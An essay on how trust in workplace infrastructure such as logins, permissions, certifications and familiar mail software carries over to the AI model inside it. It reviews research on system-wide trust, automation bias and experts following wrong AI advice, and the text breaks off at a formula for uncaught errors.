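# How trust in surrounding infrastructure transfers onto the AI model inside it

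## What permissions, certificates and familiar software say about a model's answers

Trust transfer is the process by which trust in one thing raises or lowers trust in another that people link with it. The idea comes from research on marketing and online shopping. It matters for artificial intelligence because people at work seldom use a language model on its own. They use it inside a mail program, behind the company login, under a contract with a vendor that has passed audits, and sometimes under their employer's logo. These are all infrastructure, meaning everything around the model that people may trust. Infrastructure is separate from the model's own judgment about whether a statement is true, which instruction to follow, or which action to take. Trust in the infrastructure may extend to that judgment, possibly further than the evidence warrants.

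A woman in a purchasing department wants to end a contract with a supplier and asks the assistant in her company's mail program how much notice the contract requires. The assistant answers sixty days and links to a document. She writes to the supplier that afternoon without opening the link. The answer may well be right, but it may also come from a superseded draft or a contract with somebody else. If a colleague asked why she had acted on it, she could give several honest reasons for trusting the system, but none that concern the notice period: she had to log in, the IT department approved the system, the vendor has its certificates, and she has used the mail program for ten years.

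### What each layer assures

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Word and Teams, is a useful example because Microsoft documents the layers around the model in some detail. The product's application card (Microsoft, 2026) describes the process. A user types a question in an app. Copilot looks for related material, adds what it finds to the question and sends both to a language model. The model writes a response, other software runs security, compliance and content checks on it, and the response appears in the app. The assurances apply to different parts of this process.

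- Permissions govern the search. Copilot draws on the emails, chats and documents that the person asking may already open, and on no others, as Microsoft explains in its description of the architecture. A colleague's salary file stays out of the answer, provided the company has set its permissions properly. Whether the search found the signed contract or an old draft is another question, and so is what the model made of it.
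- Data-handling terms govern what the vendor does with the text. Microsoft's *Privacy and protections* page commits the company to processing prompts and responses inside its own service boundary and to keeping them out of model training. A false answer enjoys the same protection as a true one.
- Data location is a matter of geography and law. Microsoft's EU Data Boundary is an undertaking to keep European customers' data in Europe. In early 2026 it did not cover the models from Anthropic that Microsoft had added to Copilot beside OpenAI's, and Microsoft left those models off by default in the EU, the EFTA countries and the United Kingdom. A wrong notice period can come from a server in Frankfurt as easily as from one in Virginia.
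- A compliance certification is an outside auditor's statement that an organisation or product meets a standard. Employers often pass such assurances on to staff. One American university's help page, UW-Green Bay's *Microsoft Copilot*, lists encryption, the European privacy law GDPR and ISO/IEC 27018, a standard for personal data in public clouds, among the product's protections. All of these concern the custody of data.
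- The familiar program offers continuity. The search box and the address book work as they did last year, but the model behind the assistant may have changed. For most commercial customers outside Europe, Microsoft switched Anthropic's models on by default from January 2026. A label shows when one of them is in use; the mail program around it looks the same.

None of these layers checks whether the answer is right or establishes whose instruction the model followed. An incoming email can contain text that an outsider wrote to steer the model, a technique known as prompt injection. The permission check lets the email through because the employee is allowed to read her own mail.

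Microsoft acknowledges much of this in the application card, which calls AI services "fallible and probabilistic", warns that Copilot may add information that is absent from its sources, and asks users to check. Microsoft also tests for accuracy and for groundedness (whether the sources support the answer), using other language models as graders, though the card gives no error rate. It defines performance loosely, roughly as whether the application "performs as users expect". That is reasonable for summaries, since two people can disagree about whether one is useful, but it is a poor fit for a notice period. If the employee expects a correct answer because of the login and the logo, an answer that looks correct will meet her expectations even though the contract may require ninety days.

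### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the review that supplies the standard vocabulary, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is acting on what the system produces. The two often go together, but an operator who trusts an automatic controller may lack the time to switch it on, and an employee facing a deadline may use an answer she half doubts. A questionnaire about trust is therefore weak evidence of what people did.

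Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's real capabilities. Trust that exceeds those capabilities is overtrust. Lee and See's example is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours while its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Too little trust is also a problem. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits. Over-reliance means acting on a wrong output. It overlaps with automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice over other available evidence, or to miss a problem because the automation did not flag it.

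Calibration can fail when trust isn't specific to each function. Lee and See call trust functionally specific when it follows the capabilities of each sub-function, and unspecific when it reflects the system as a whole. An employee with specific trust might trust the assistant in her mail system to find a document but not to read a termination clause. If her trust is unspecific, she has one opinion of the whole mail system, so she trusts the assistant more because the system has delivered her mail reliably for ten years.

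Lee and See sort the grounds for trusting a machine into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the machine does, including its record, reliability and ability at the task. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it for that. In the purchasing department, a tally of past answers checked against the contracts would be information about performance. Knowing that the assistant retrieves documents and then composes text from them is information about process, and knowing that the employer bought it to help staff with their paperwork is information about purpose.

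People also infer one basis of trust from another. If they know the designer's intent, they infer the process, and if they understand the process, they estimate the performance. Lee and See regard such inferences as a normal and often helpful part of trust. But with an assistant at work, the employee may know nothing about its performance on contract questions, even though she knows a good deal about its purpose (her employer approved the product) and something about its process (it respects her permissions). She fills the gap by inferring performance from the process that controls access, which is separate from the process that turns a contract into the words "sixty days".

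### How trust passes between linked things

In *An Experimental Examination of the Effects of the Nature and Direction of Hypertext Links*, Stewart and Zhang (2002) describe trust transfer as basing initial trust in an unknown target on its relationship with something already trusted. They explain it through entitativity, a term from social psychology for the degree to which separate things look like a group. People form an impression of a group quickly and interpret later information to fit it. Once they have judged one member, they tend to judge the others alike. Things look more like a group when they appear to interact and when they appear similar.

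Stewart (2003), in *Trust Transfer on the World Wide Web*, tested trust transfer on shoppers. When one website linked to another, people saw the two organisations as more alike and more likely to do business together, and those perceptions raised trust in the linked site. A picture of a building on a shop's website raised people's stated intention to buy from it. A physical store is some evidence of a real business, but a dishonest shop can post a picture of one as easily as an honest shop can.

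Stewart's paper with Zhang adds a pretest with 114 usable responses, in which participants shopped for a laptop using a trusted computing magazine's site and an unknown vendor's site. Participants who saw any link between the two perceived more interaction than those who saw none, but no more similarity. Perceived interaction was associated with higher trust in the vendor (a coefficient of 0.21), while similarity made no detectable difference. These effects are modest and come from a pilot, but if they carry over to software, an assistant inside a mail program ought to be a strong candidate for trust transfer, since it shares a window and a login with the program and visibly works on the same messages. Stewart and Zhang also considered whether a link from an unknown site might lower trust in the known one. An assistant that makes mistakes could likewise lower trust in the mail program.

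Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, apply the theory to chatbots. They argue that trust in familiar networks and cloud platforms, in devices such as phones, and in older applications such as search engines shapes people's willingness to rely on generative AI before they have used it. They used the theory to help choose questions for a trust scale, which they developed with 1,546 people in China and the United States and checked with another 1,426. They found four dimensions of trust, including competence trust and perceived risk. This is thin evidence for transfer, because a questionnaire of that kind can establish how trust in AI is structured but not whether any of it comes from trust in the phone or the cloud.

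There is also reason to doubt that trust spreads by default. Lee and See found no reliable relationship in the literature between people's general trust in human nature and institutions and their trust in a specific partner. Employees, for instance, judge a supervisor by ability, integrity and benevolence, and the organisation by its support and fairness, so they may trust the company without trusting their manager. Whether trust transfers from a program to the model inside it therefore needs to be tested case by case.

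An assistant is more closely linked to the company that made it than one website is to another, and philosophers have studied that link separately. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) treats the assistant and its developer as two objects of trust. Users may have expectations about each one's competence (whether it can do the job) and alignment (whether it serves their interests). In their account, a trustworthy assistant requires a competent and well-intentioned developer, but such a developer can still release an assistant that behaves in ways nobody intended. The developer's interests can also conflict with the user's. In one of the paper's examples, a user sees a travel assistant as a trusted friend, but its developer has designed it to favour airlines and hotels that paid for access. Often, more than one company is involved. A Copilot answer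 depends on Microsoft and either OpenAI or Anthropic, as well as on settings chosen by the employee's own IT department.

Manzini and colleagues also describe an attitude they call confidence, which fits the purchasing department well. A hospital patient usually knows nothing about the motives of the doctor on duty, so she relies on professional norms, certifications and the law. That is sensible as long as they cover what she is worried about, as a medical licence does. A certificate for data handling doesn't cover how well a model reads contracts.

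### Cues and the Trustworthiness Assessment Model

Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, give the most detailed account of how a person forms an opinion of a system. Their Trustworthiness Assessment Model starts from the premise that people can't observe trustworthiness directly, so they infer it from cues. A cue is any information a person uses to judge whether a system is trustworthy, such as an answer it gave, a published accuracy figure, the look of the interface, a certification label or a company logo. The model adapts psychological research on how strangers judge one another, for example when an observer concludes from someone's colourful clothes and talkativeness that they are an extravert.

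An accurate judgment depends on four conditions. On the system's side, the cue has to correlate with the system's actual trustworthiness (relevance) and be accessible to the user (availability). The user then has to notice the cue (detection) and give it the right weight (utilisation). For the notice period, the rate at which the assistant misreports contract terms would be a highly relevant cue, but it is probably not available to her. The link to the source document was available. She may have noticed it and been reassured by its mere presence, which would be a failure of utilisation. The brand of the mail program is available and hard to miss, but Schlicker and colleagues class brand popularity among the less relevant cues.

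A university chatbot can have both relevant and irrelevant cues to how reliable its answers are. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (Hannig, Trappen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes changes to how a system behaves from changes only to how it looks. A lower "temperature" setting, which makes a model's wording less random, may reduce its false statements. Adding the university's logo does not change the model, but users may see the logo as a sign of the institution's approval and become less cautious.

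Schlicker and colleagues add that trustworthiness is relative to the standards of the person assessing it. A diagnostic system that is right 85% of the time may be good enough for a novice who would do worse alone, but not for an expert who demands 95%. Certificates and endorsements, which they call secondary cues because they come from somebody else's assessment, may therefore reflect other people's standards and perhaps none of the user's. A designer reports the figures that mattered to the designer, a certifier applies a published standard, and senior management asks whether the product will cut costs. Even if all of them are honest, an employee would be wrong to assume that their approval means the system meets her own standards.

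Such endorsements affect how much people trust a system. In an interview study that applied the model, Schlicker, Lechner and colleagues found that trust ranged from none to complete, and that third-party involvement in developing and testing the systems crucially influenced people's assessments. This gives companies a motive to supply endorsements regardless of the product's quality. In *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, Liao and Sundar (2022) argue for distinguishing an AI model's trustworthiness from how it is communicated, because someone can manipulate the cues without changing the model. They add that even well-meaning designers can mislead users if they assume that users weigh every piece of information perfectly.

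### When the inference is sound

Judging a model by its surroundings is not foolish in itself. No employee can audit a language model before asking about a contract, and a firm that pays for careful security work may well be a firm that tests its models carefully too. How far a cue ought to move her depends on a comparison: how common the cue is among products that are accurate, and how common it is among products that are not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts this most simply in terms of odds:

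odds after seeing the cue = odds before × (share of accurate products with the cue ÷ share of inaccurate products with the cue)

Suppose half of all products on the market are accurate. Suppose also that 90% of the accurate products and 80% of the inaccurate ones carry a certain badge. Seeing the badge multiplies the odds that a product is accurate by 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125. The odds rise from 1:1 to 1.125:1, so the probability rises from 50% to about 53%. The badge is almost useless as evidence of accuracy because most inaccurate products have it too.

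Suppose a user believes that only 20% of inaccurate products carry the badge. For her the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.2, or 4.5, and the probability is 4.5 ÷ 5.5, or about 82%. She calculates correctly, but she wrongly thinks the badge is hard for an inaccurate product to get. The evidence supports a probability of only 53%, so her error is the extra 29 points of trust, not trust transfer itself.

Users can also trust a badge too little. If only 20% of inaccurate products carry the badge but a cynical user assumes 80% do, her confidence that a badged product is accurate rises only to 53% when it should rise to 82%. We can't tell whether a user is right to ignore all badges without knowing what shares of accurate and inaccurate products carry them.

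Several badges together make the problem worse. Someone who sees three badges, gives each a ratio of 4.5 and treats them as independent will multiply the three ratios and arrive at 99%. If every vendor with a competent lawyer acquires all three at once, the second and third add no information to the first. A workplace assistant's login, certificates and familiar program tend to arrive together in this way, since a large vendor brings all three.

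A genuine privacy seal was once a reason to trust a website less. Benjamin Edelman of Harvard Business School examined more than 500,000 leading websites, using safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service on whose advisory board he sat. *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* reports that 5.4% of sites with a privacy seal from the certifier TRUSTe were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest. His *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* attributes the difference to lax checking, because when a certifier verifies little, the sites that seek its seal are the less trustworthy ones.

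TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Neither fact settles the dispute, because a certifier can reject 12% of applicants and still certify a worse-than-average group if bad sites are more likely to apply. TRUSTe's better point was that it certified adherence to its standards for consumer privacy. A site could meet those standards and still be unsafe in some other respect.

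The likelihood ratio depends on both the cue and the claim. Well-kept permissions are strong evidence that the assistant will not show the purchasing department the payroll. For the claim that it reads contracts correctly, their ratio is probably close to 1, and somewhat higher if careful vendors tend to be careful about everything. An employer's approval could be strong evidence for that claim if the employer first tried the assistant on a hundred of its own contracts, but rather weak evidence if it only reviewed the data-handling terms. The employee can't tell which of these happened, because the approval looks the same to her either way.

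Even if she correctly estimated that the assistant was right 95% of the time, she would not know whether this answer was one of the 5% that are wrong. As Schlicker and colleagues point out, the end user has to decide that. The linked contract can help her tell a right answer from a wrong one, but badges and logins cannot, because they are the same for every answer.

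## Experiments on whether trust spreads between parts of one system

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have tested whether people tend to trust each part of a system according to its own record, called component-specific trust, or treat the parts as one unit, so that experience with any part changes their trust in all of them, called system-wide trust. Suppose an operator watches two gauges, each with an automated aid that warns her of faults, and one aid is often wrong. Her trust is component-specific if she still trusts the other aid as much as before, and system-wide if the first aid's mistakes make her doubt both.

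The earliest results favoured component-specific trust. In the early 1990s, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, each of which they could control by hand or leave to the automation. One subsystem occasionally failed to act, while the other two worked perfectly. Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022) review this research in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* and report that trust in one subsystem could change without any change in trust in the others.

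### Gauges

Keller and Rice reached the opposite conclusion in *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009). Their participants flew a simulated drone and checked two gauges for system failures. Each gauge had an aid that was 100%, 85% or 75% reliable, and participants could accept or ignore its advice. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) reports that one unreliable aid lowered trust in the reliable one. The 2009 sample was small and came from a single university. With only two gauges, the unreliable aid also made up half the system, so distrusting the whole system wasn't clearly a mistake.

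Rice and Geels (2010) used four gauges, so that the good aids outnumbered the bad one three to one. They dropped the flying task, in case the strain of multitasking had caused the effect, and had the bad aid miss failures instead of raising false alarms. Participants still showed system-wide trust, even when they had accurate, detailed information about each aid's reliability, according to Winter, Rice and Reid in *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust*. Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011) also used four gauges in *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, with aids that were either 70% or 100% reliable. Information and feedback improved participants' performance, but the rate at which they agreed with the aids remained largely system-wide. These are the most informative of the gauge results, because participants who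 knew each aid's record can't have doubted the good aids simply because they didn't know which ones were reliable.

Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013), in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, increased the number of gauges to eight. One aid was 70% reliable and the other seven were perfect. The faulty aid either raised false alarms or missed real failures. Both kinds of error reduced participants' compliance (responding when an aid gives a warning) and reliance (in the narrow sense of carrying on when an aid is silent) with the seven perfect aids, and false alarms reduced both more. False alarms may have had the larger effect because an operator has to respond to them but can overlook a miss.

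### Oxygen masks and fuel lights

Rice's group next studied passengers, who know much less about an aircraft than its operators do. Winter, Rice and Reid asked 98 Europeans in an online survey to imagine a four-hour flight. One group read that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake and that the pilot had assured everyone there was no emergency. The other group read about an uneventful flight. Both then rated their trust in the automation behind the masks, autopilot, flaps, landing gear and seat-back video screens on a scale from −3 to +3. Those who read about the failure reported less trust, and for most of the unrelated devices the difference was nearly as large as for the masks.

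Rice, Winter and colleagues repeated the survey with 94 Americans, then gave another 120 a story about a rental car whose low-fuel light comes on when the tank is almost full. Distrust spread to other devices in both scenarios, including the car's cruise control and antilock brakes. The researchers also tested whether a dozen or so characteristics, including age, income and education, predicted how much trust people lost in devices that had not failed. Only one did, which was how negatively people said they felt when automation fails. It accounted for 21% of the variation in the flight scenario and 18% in the car scenario. This only weakly supports the suggestion that emotion drives the effect, because we would expect people who hate failures to react badly to one, and the flight analysis included only 49 people.

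*System Wide Trust*, by Mehta and Rice, is the largest flight survey of automation failure in this group, with 392 participants, half from India and half from the United States. Besides the machines, participants rated five people: the pilot, the co-pilot, the flight attendants, the maintenance manager and the airline's chief executive. After the mask failure, they trusted both the machines and the people less, including the chief executive. The effect remained large when Mehta and Rice left the masks out of the analysis. Americans reacted more strongly than Indians. Participants' feelings about the scenario statistically accounted for much or all of the drop in trust, but they reported both in the same questionnaire, so it is hard to know which came first.

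Distrust can also pass from a person to a machine. Mehta, Chauhan and colleagues (2019), in *Does a SWT Reverse Contagion Effect Exist from Humans to Automation?*, told some of their 400 participants that the pilot had begun a descent by mistake. Those participants trusted the aircraft's automated devices less.

Passengers may have good reason to connect a failed component with the others, though Winter and colleagues consider this somewhat illogical. The same airline maintains the masks and the flaps, and if it neglects one it may well neglect the other. Passengers could also reasonably lose some trust in the maintenance manager, and even in the chief executive, after one piece of bad news. The gauge experiments are better evidence that participants made a mistake, because the experimenters fixed each aid's reliability and told some participants what it was.

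### When people told the parts apart

Lopez and colleagues had 82 students adjust the lights in four rooms of a simulated house, either by hand or by delegating to a voice assistant. Half the students had one assistant for the whole house, and half had a different voice for each room. Everything worked in the first 12 trials. In the next 48, the living-room lighting was only 60% reliable, while the lighting in the other rooms still worked every time.

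With four voices, trust in the living room fell from 45 to 24 on a 100-point scale, and trust in the other rooms did not change significantly. With one voice, trust in the living room fell from 47 to 21, but trust in the other rooms rose from about 46 to between 63 and 68. Lopez and colleagues count this as system-wide trust because a fault in one room changed the ratings of all. But people who rate the living room 40 points below the rest are plainly not treating the house as one unit. The result looks more like a contrast effect, in which a good part seems better beside a bad one. Lopez and colleagues also consider that these students may have been correcting their initial caution, since 46 is a low score for lights that had never failed.

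The number of voices made no detectable difference to how often students used the automation. The averages did follow the same pattern as the ratings. With one voice, use of the reliable rooms' automation rose from about 35% of trials to 51%, while with four voices it hardly changed. The difference could easily have been chance, but a larger experiment might have detected an effect.

Experienced operators have also distinguished between parts of a system. In *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, Dolan (2024) reports an experiment by Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and his colleagues. Thirteen fighter pilots in a cockpit simulator each supervised four drones through six missions, and in four of the missions one drone made an error. The pilots' trust in the other drones did not fall significantly. With only thirteen pilots, the experiment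 could have missed a modest effect, and Lyons asked for replication. The task also made the faulty drone easy to identify. In the design described in *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems* (Mator and Piper), the faulty drone lagged behind the formation, and if the pilot did not report the error within 20 seconds, a controller told him about it over the headset.

Lopez and colleagues suggest that time and freedom help explain why the smart-home students separated the parts and the students at gauges did not. Only three of the studies they reviewed, including the two by Lee and Moray, ran over several days, and all three were among the few that found component-specific trust. Many of the experiments that found system-wide trust put participants under time pressure or gave them a difficult or second task. The smart-home students worked at their own pace and could always move the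 slider themselves.

Another possibility is that distrust spreads mainly between parts that do similar jobs, but the evidence is mixed. Lopez and colleagues describe an experiment in which distrust spread among four drones even though they differed in colour, size and wing shape, perhaps because participants still saw them all as drones. Lyons and his colleagues gave some drones different names and hinted at different capabilities. This also made no difference, but their experiment had no detectable spread to reduce. The passengers carried their distrust from oxygen masks to landing gear, which share almost nothing except the aircraft. If a shared owner is enough, trust could pass between a mail program and the model inside it even though they do different work.

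### From good parts to a doubtful one

Nearly all of these experiments track how distrust spreads from a faulty part of a system to parts that work well. In an office, by contrast, the login, permissions and mail program work well, and the doubt is about the model. Evidence that a faulty gauge lowers trust in the gauges around it doesn't establish that reliable gauges would raise trust in a faulty one.

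A failure may change trust more than a success does, even for someone who reasons perfectly. Suppose an operator believes that a device is either good, and right 99% of the time, or poor, and right 70% of the time. A poor device is 30 times as likely to make an error (30% against 1%), so a single error divides the odds that the device is good by 30. A correct result multiplies those odds by only 0.99 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.4, so she needs about ten correct results in a row to make up for one error. A failure therefore gives her a strong reason to revise her opinion of the device, and perhaps of whatever is connected to it. A day of normal operation gives her only a weak reason, though the evidence from ten years of such days adds up.

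In principle, system-wide trust can also raise trust in an unreliable part. In the eight-gauge experiment, one aid was 70% reliable and the other seven were perfect, so their average reliability was (70 + 7 × 100) ÷ 8, or 96.25%. An operator who trusted all eight at that level would undertrust each perfect aid by less than four percentage points and overtrust the faulty one by more than 26. Researchers have concentrated on the lost trust in the good aids, but on this assumption the overtrust in the faulty one is the larger individual error.

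*Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) reports an experiment that comes close to showing that trust spreads between parts of one system. In it, 161 students supervised four simulated drones that labelled targets as enemy or friendly. For some students, one drone was 70% accurate and the other three were perfect. Students could accept a drone's label without checking it or open a photograph and look at it for up to 2.5 seconds. When they had no accuracy figures or feedback, they rated their trust in all four drones about the same and checked them about equally. When they had this information, their ratings matched the drones' real accuracy better, but their performance did not improve.

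This doesn't prove that the reliable drones raised trust in the faulty one. Students without feedback may not have known which drone was at fault. Shaw also had no group with four faulty drones, or with one faulty drone on its own, so we can't tell how much students would have trusted the faulty drone in those conditions. A direct test would keep the faulty part's reliability at 70%, vary the reliability of the parts around it, and measure whether trust in the faulty part rose as the others improved.

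Reliable infrastructure might lower trust in the AI model inside it. If the contrast in the smart home works in both directions, a poor component could look worse in reliable surroundings. For example, an employee whose mail program has never lost a message might be less forgiving of an assistant that invents a notice period.

### From dials to office software

Shaw's students without feedback most closely resemble the employee in the purchasing department, who also gets no error rate and little feedback. In most of the other experiments, people could find out about a mistake soon after it happened. Lopez's voice assistants announced their own failures. A language model that misreads a contract doesn't announce its mistake, and the employee may learn of it months later or never. Until she does, nothing triggers the distrust seen in the laboratory, and she keeps whatever good opinion she started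 with.

Another difference is that gauges sit side by side and do the same job, whereas the mail program contains the assistant and supplies it with messages. Stewart and Zhang found that visible interaction raises trust, which suggests that trust transfers more strongly from the mail program to the assistant than between gauges. But the difference in function might weaken the transfer, and a dial-watching task can't show which effect is larger.

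The airline scenarios are closer to the office in one respect, because passengers, like office workers, judge equipment they don't understand from a company they have heard of. But the respondents knew only one fact about an imaginary aircraft when they rated each device, so they had almost no way to rate the landing gear on its own record. Rice and colleagues expected behaviour to match such ratings, since the gauge experiments had measured behaviour. The later smart home and drone results give reason to doubt this, because ratings shifted more clearly than actions.

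A language model also does many jobs, so trust can spread between its tasks. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a paper on students' use of an AI agent, cites earlier research in which people carried their expectations of a multi-purpose system from one task to the next and revised them slowly. So a month of good email summaries could raise an employee's trust in the assistant's reading of contracts. According to the paper, when an agent sends an email or changes a file, the user also has to judge whether it should have acted at all, a judgment that reading a gauge doesn't require.

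Experiments on wrong advice from a single AI adviser measure over-reliance more directly, and Hannig and colleagues' comparison of a university's chatbot with ChatGPT comes closer to measuring the effect of an institution's name. Neither replaces a test that varies the infrastructure and measures trust in each layer. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) noted a lack of research on how the organisational and social factors around AI systems affect trust. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) uses separate questions to measure trust in a human adviser, in the AI and in the two as a team. Researchers could use the same method to ask office workers how much they trust the mail program, the vendor and the model.

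## Experiments on people following an AI's wrong advice

Suppose the purchasing department's contract requires ninety days' notice, but the assistant says sixty. An employee who writes to the supplier based on that answer makes a commission error, which means following a wrong recommendation. If she asks for a summary of the contract and it leaves out an automatic-renewal clause, she may never look for one, which would be an omission error. Automation bias includes both kinds of error. Researchers first measured them in simulated cockpits, and more recently they have tested commission errors with language models, often by giving doctors wrong diagnoses.

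### Errors in the cockpit

In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of computerised aircraft fly scenarios in which they could miss problems the automation failed to report or follow its wrong advice. In one cockpit experiment, every pilot who received a false alert telling them to shut off an engine did so, although the same pilots said in interviews that they would only have reduced its power to idle.

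*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half of them also had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them which button to press. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the gauges and the map were always right.

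Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (about 41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), and nearly a quarter followed all six. They still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others.

These students underestimated the aid's reliability, which was 94%. Their average estimates were 81% and 82%. Over-reliance therefore doesn't require overtrust. A likelier explanation is that they were busy. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a later review, found that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention, as the joystick did here. An employee with forty emails to answer could act on a wrong notice period even if she thought little of the assistant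 and nothing around it had raised her opinion of it.

### Doctors and wrong diagnoses

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unmodified recommendations, and the other half could consult recommendations to which the researchers had added errors for three of the six cases. Using ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of the physicians used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

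Physicians given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

The 14-point loss is an average over all six cases, including three with sound recommendations, so it understates the harm of a wrong one. If the flawed recommendations affected only their own cases, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. The loss combines the effect of being misled with the effect of not getting good advice. A physician who would have missed the diagnosis without AI, for example, was affected only by the lack of good advice. Because the trial had no group working without AI, we can't tell how far the physicians fell below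 their unaided level.

We also can't tell from the trial whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it, but participants were still susceptible to wrong advice afterward. There is other evidence that a short course does little. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by Puppart and Aru in which a brief lesson in AI literacy did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations.

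Specialists also follow wrong advice, though the rate depends on how researchers count it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) asked pathology experts to estimate whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, then showed them an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, the experts switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 cases and gave up a correct judgment in 38, which is about 7% of all assessments but more than half of the switches. Time pressure did not change how often they gave up a correct judgment, but it made the resulting errors larger.

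The rate was much lower in a trial of AI-assisted lung pathology. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists lost accuracy after AI help in only 0.6% of observations. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, so pathologists had few opportunities to follow bad advice. Twelve observations met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer, which is 0.2% of all observations but 10% of those in which the model was wrong. The 0.2% figure is more useful to a hospital deciding whether to buy this model, while the 10% figure is a better measure of how well pathologists catch its errors.

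### When a citation looks convincing

The purchasing assistant linked its answer to a document that the employee did not open. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people do read the sources. They built CORA, a system in which a language model answers questions using passages retrieved from dermatology textbooks and guidelines. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries, nearly all fully trained, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported the answer, and could change their own. The researchers used CORA's real errors rather than planting any.

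The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Their response to CORA's errors depended heavily on the passages it cited. In cases where CORA was wrong and the physician had started with the right answer, physicians kept their answer 23 times out of 25 when none of the passages seemed to support CORA, but only 8 times out of 23 when at least one did.

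Giving the citations some weight was reasonable, since by majority judgment CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where a citation supported its answer and 65.8% of those where none did. But a supporting passage also makes the remaining errors harder to catch, because a passage can be about the right disease and drug without establishing the answer.

The 35% and 92% figures come from only 48 decisions, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign convincing citations at random. Physicians may have judged a passage supportive because they were already unsure of their own answer. An experiment that paired the same wrong answer with good, irrelevant and missing citations would test whether the citations themselves affected physicians' decisions.

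Chanda and colleagues also withheld the names of the textbooks and guidelines, so that physicians would judge the text without relying on the institution behind it. That was sensible for their purpose, but a study of trust transfer would vary those names. Most other wrong-advice experiments also hold the infrastructure constant. Everyone in the Pakistani trial had ChatGPT, for example, and no group saw the same advice under a hospital's logo or inside its records system. These experiments measure the harm from misplaced trust, but they can't be used to identify the source of that trust.

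### Does high trust predict the mistake?

In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), participants worked through 30 problems. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from their symptoms. For each problem, they chose an answer, saw a simulated AI's recommendation and its stated confidence, and made a final choice. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The researchers used each rating as the measure of the participant's trust at the start of the next problem.

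Srinivasan and Thomason looked at cases in which the participant's first answer differed from the AI's. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. But they also rejected more of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low (68%, compared with 40% otherwise). Across the three versions of the experiment, the correlation between trust and over-reliance ranged from 0.50 to 0.78.

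Those correlations make trust look like a better predictor than it is. The researchers grouped decisions by trust level and correlated the groups' averages, which hides most of the variation between individual decisions. This part of the research also included only 20 doctors. Since the researchers didn't assign trust at random, the more trusting participants may simply have been less sure of their own knowledge.

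Still, the direction is plausible and compatible with the result from Skitka's students. Busy people can over-rely on a machine they don't especially trust, and trusting it more increases that over-reliance. High trust also made participants more willing to accept correct advice, so a trust rating alone is weak evidence of whether someone can tell good advice from bad. Raees and Papangelis (2026) make the same distinction in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, and recommend measuring separately how people respond to correct and incorrect advice.

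### What fewer checks cost

We can estimate the harm done by misplaced trust at work from how often the assistant is wrong, how often people check it, and how often a check finds the error.

uncaught errors = error rate × (1 − share of answers checked × share of errors a check detects)

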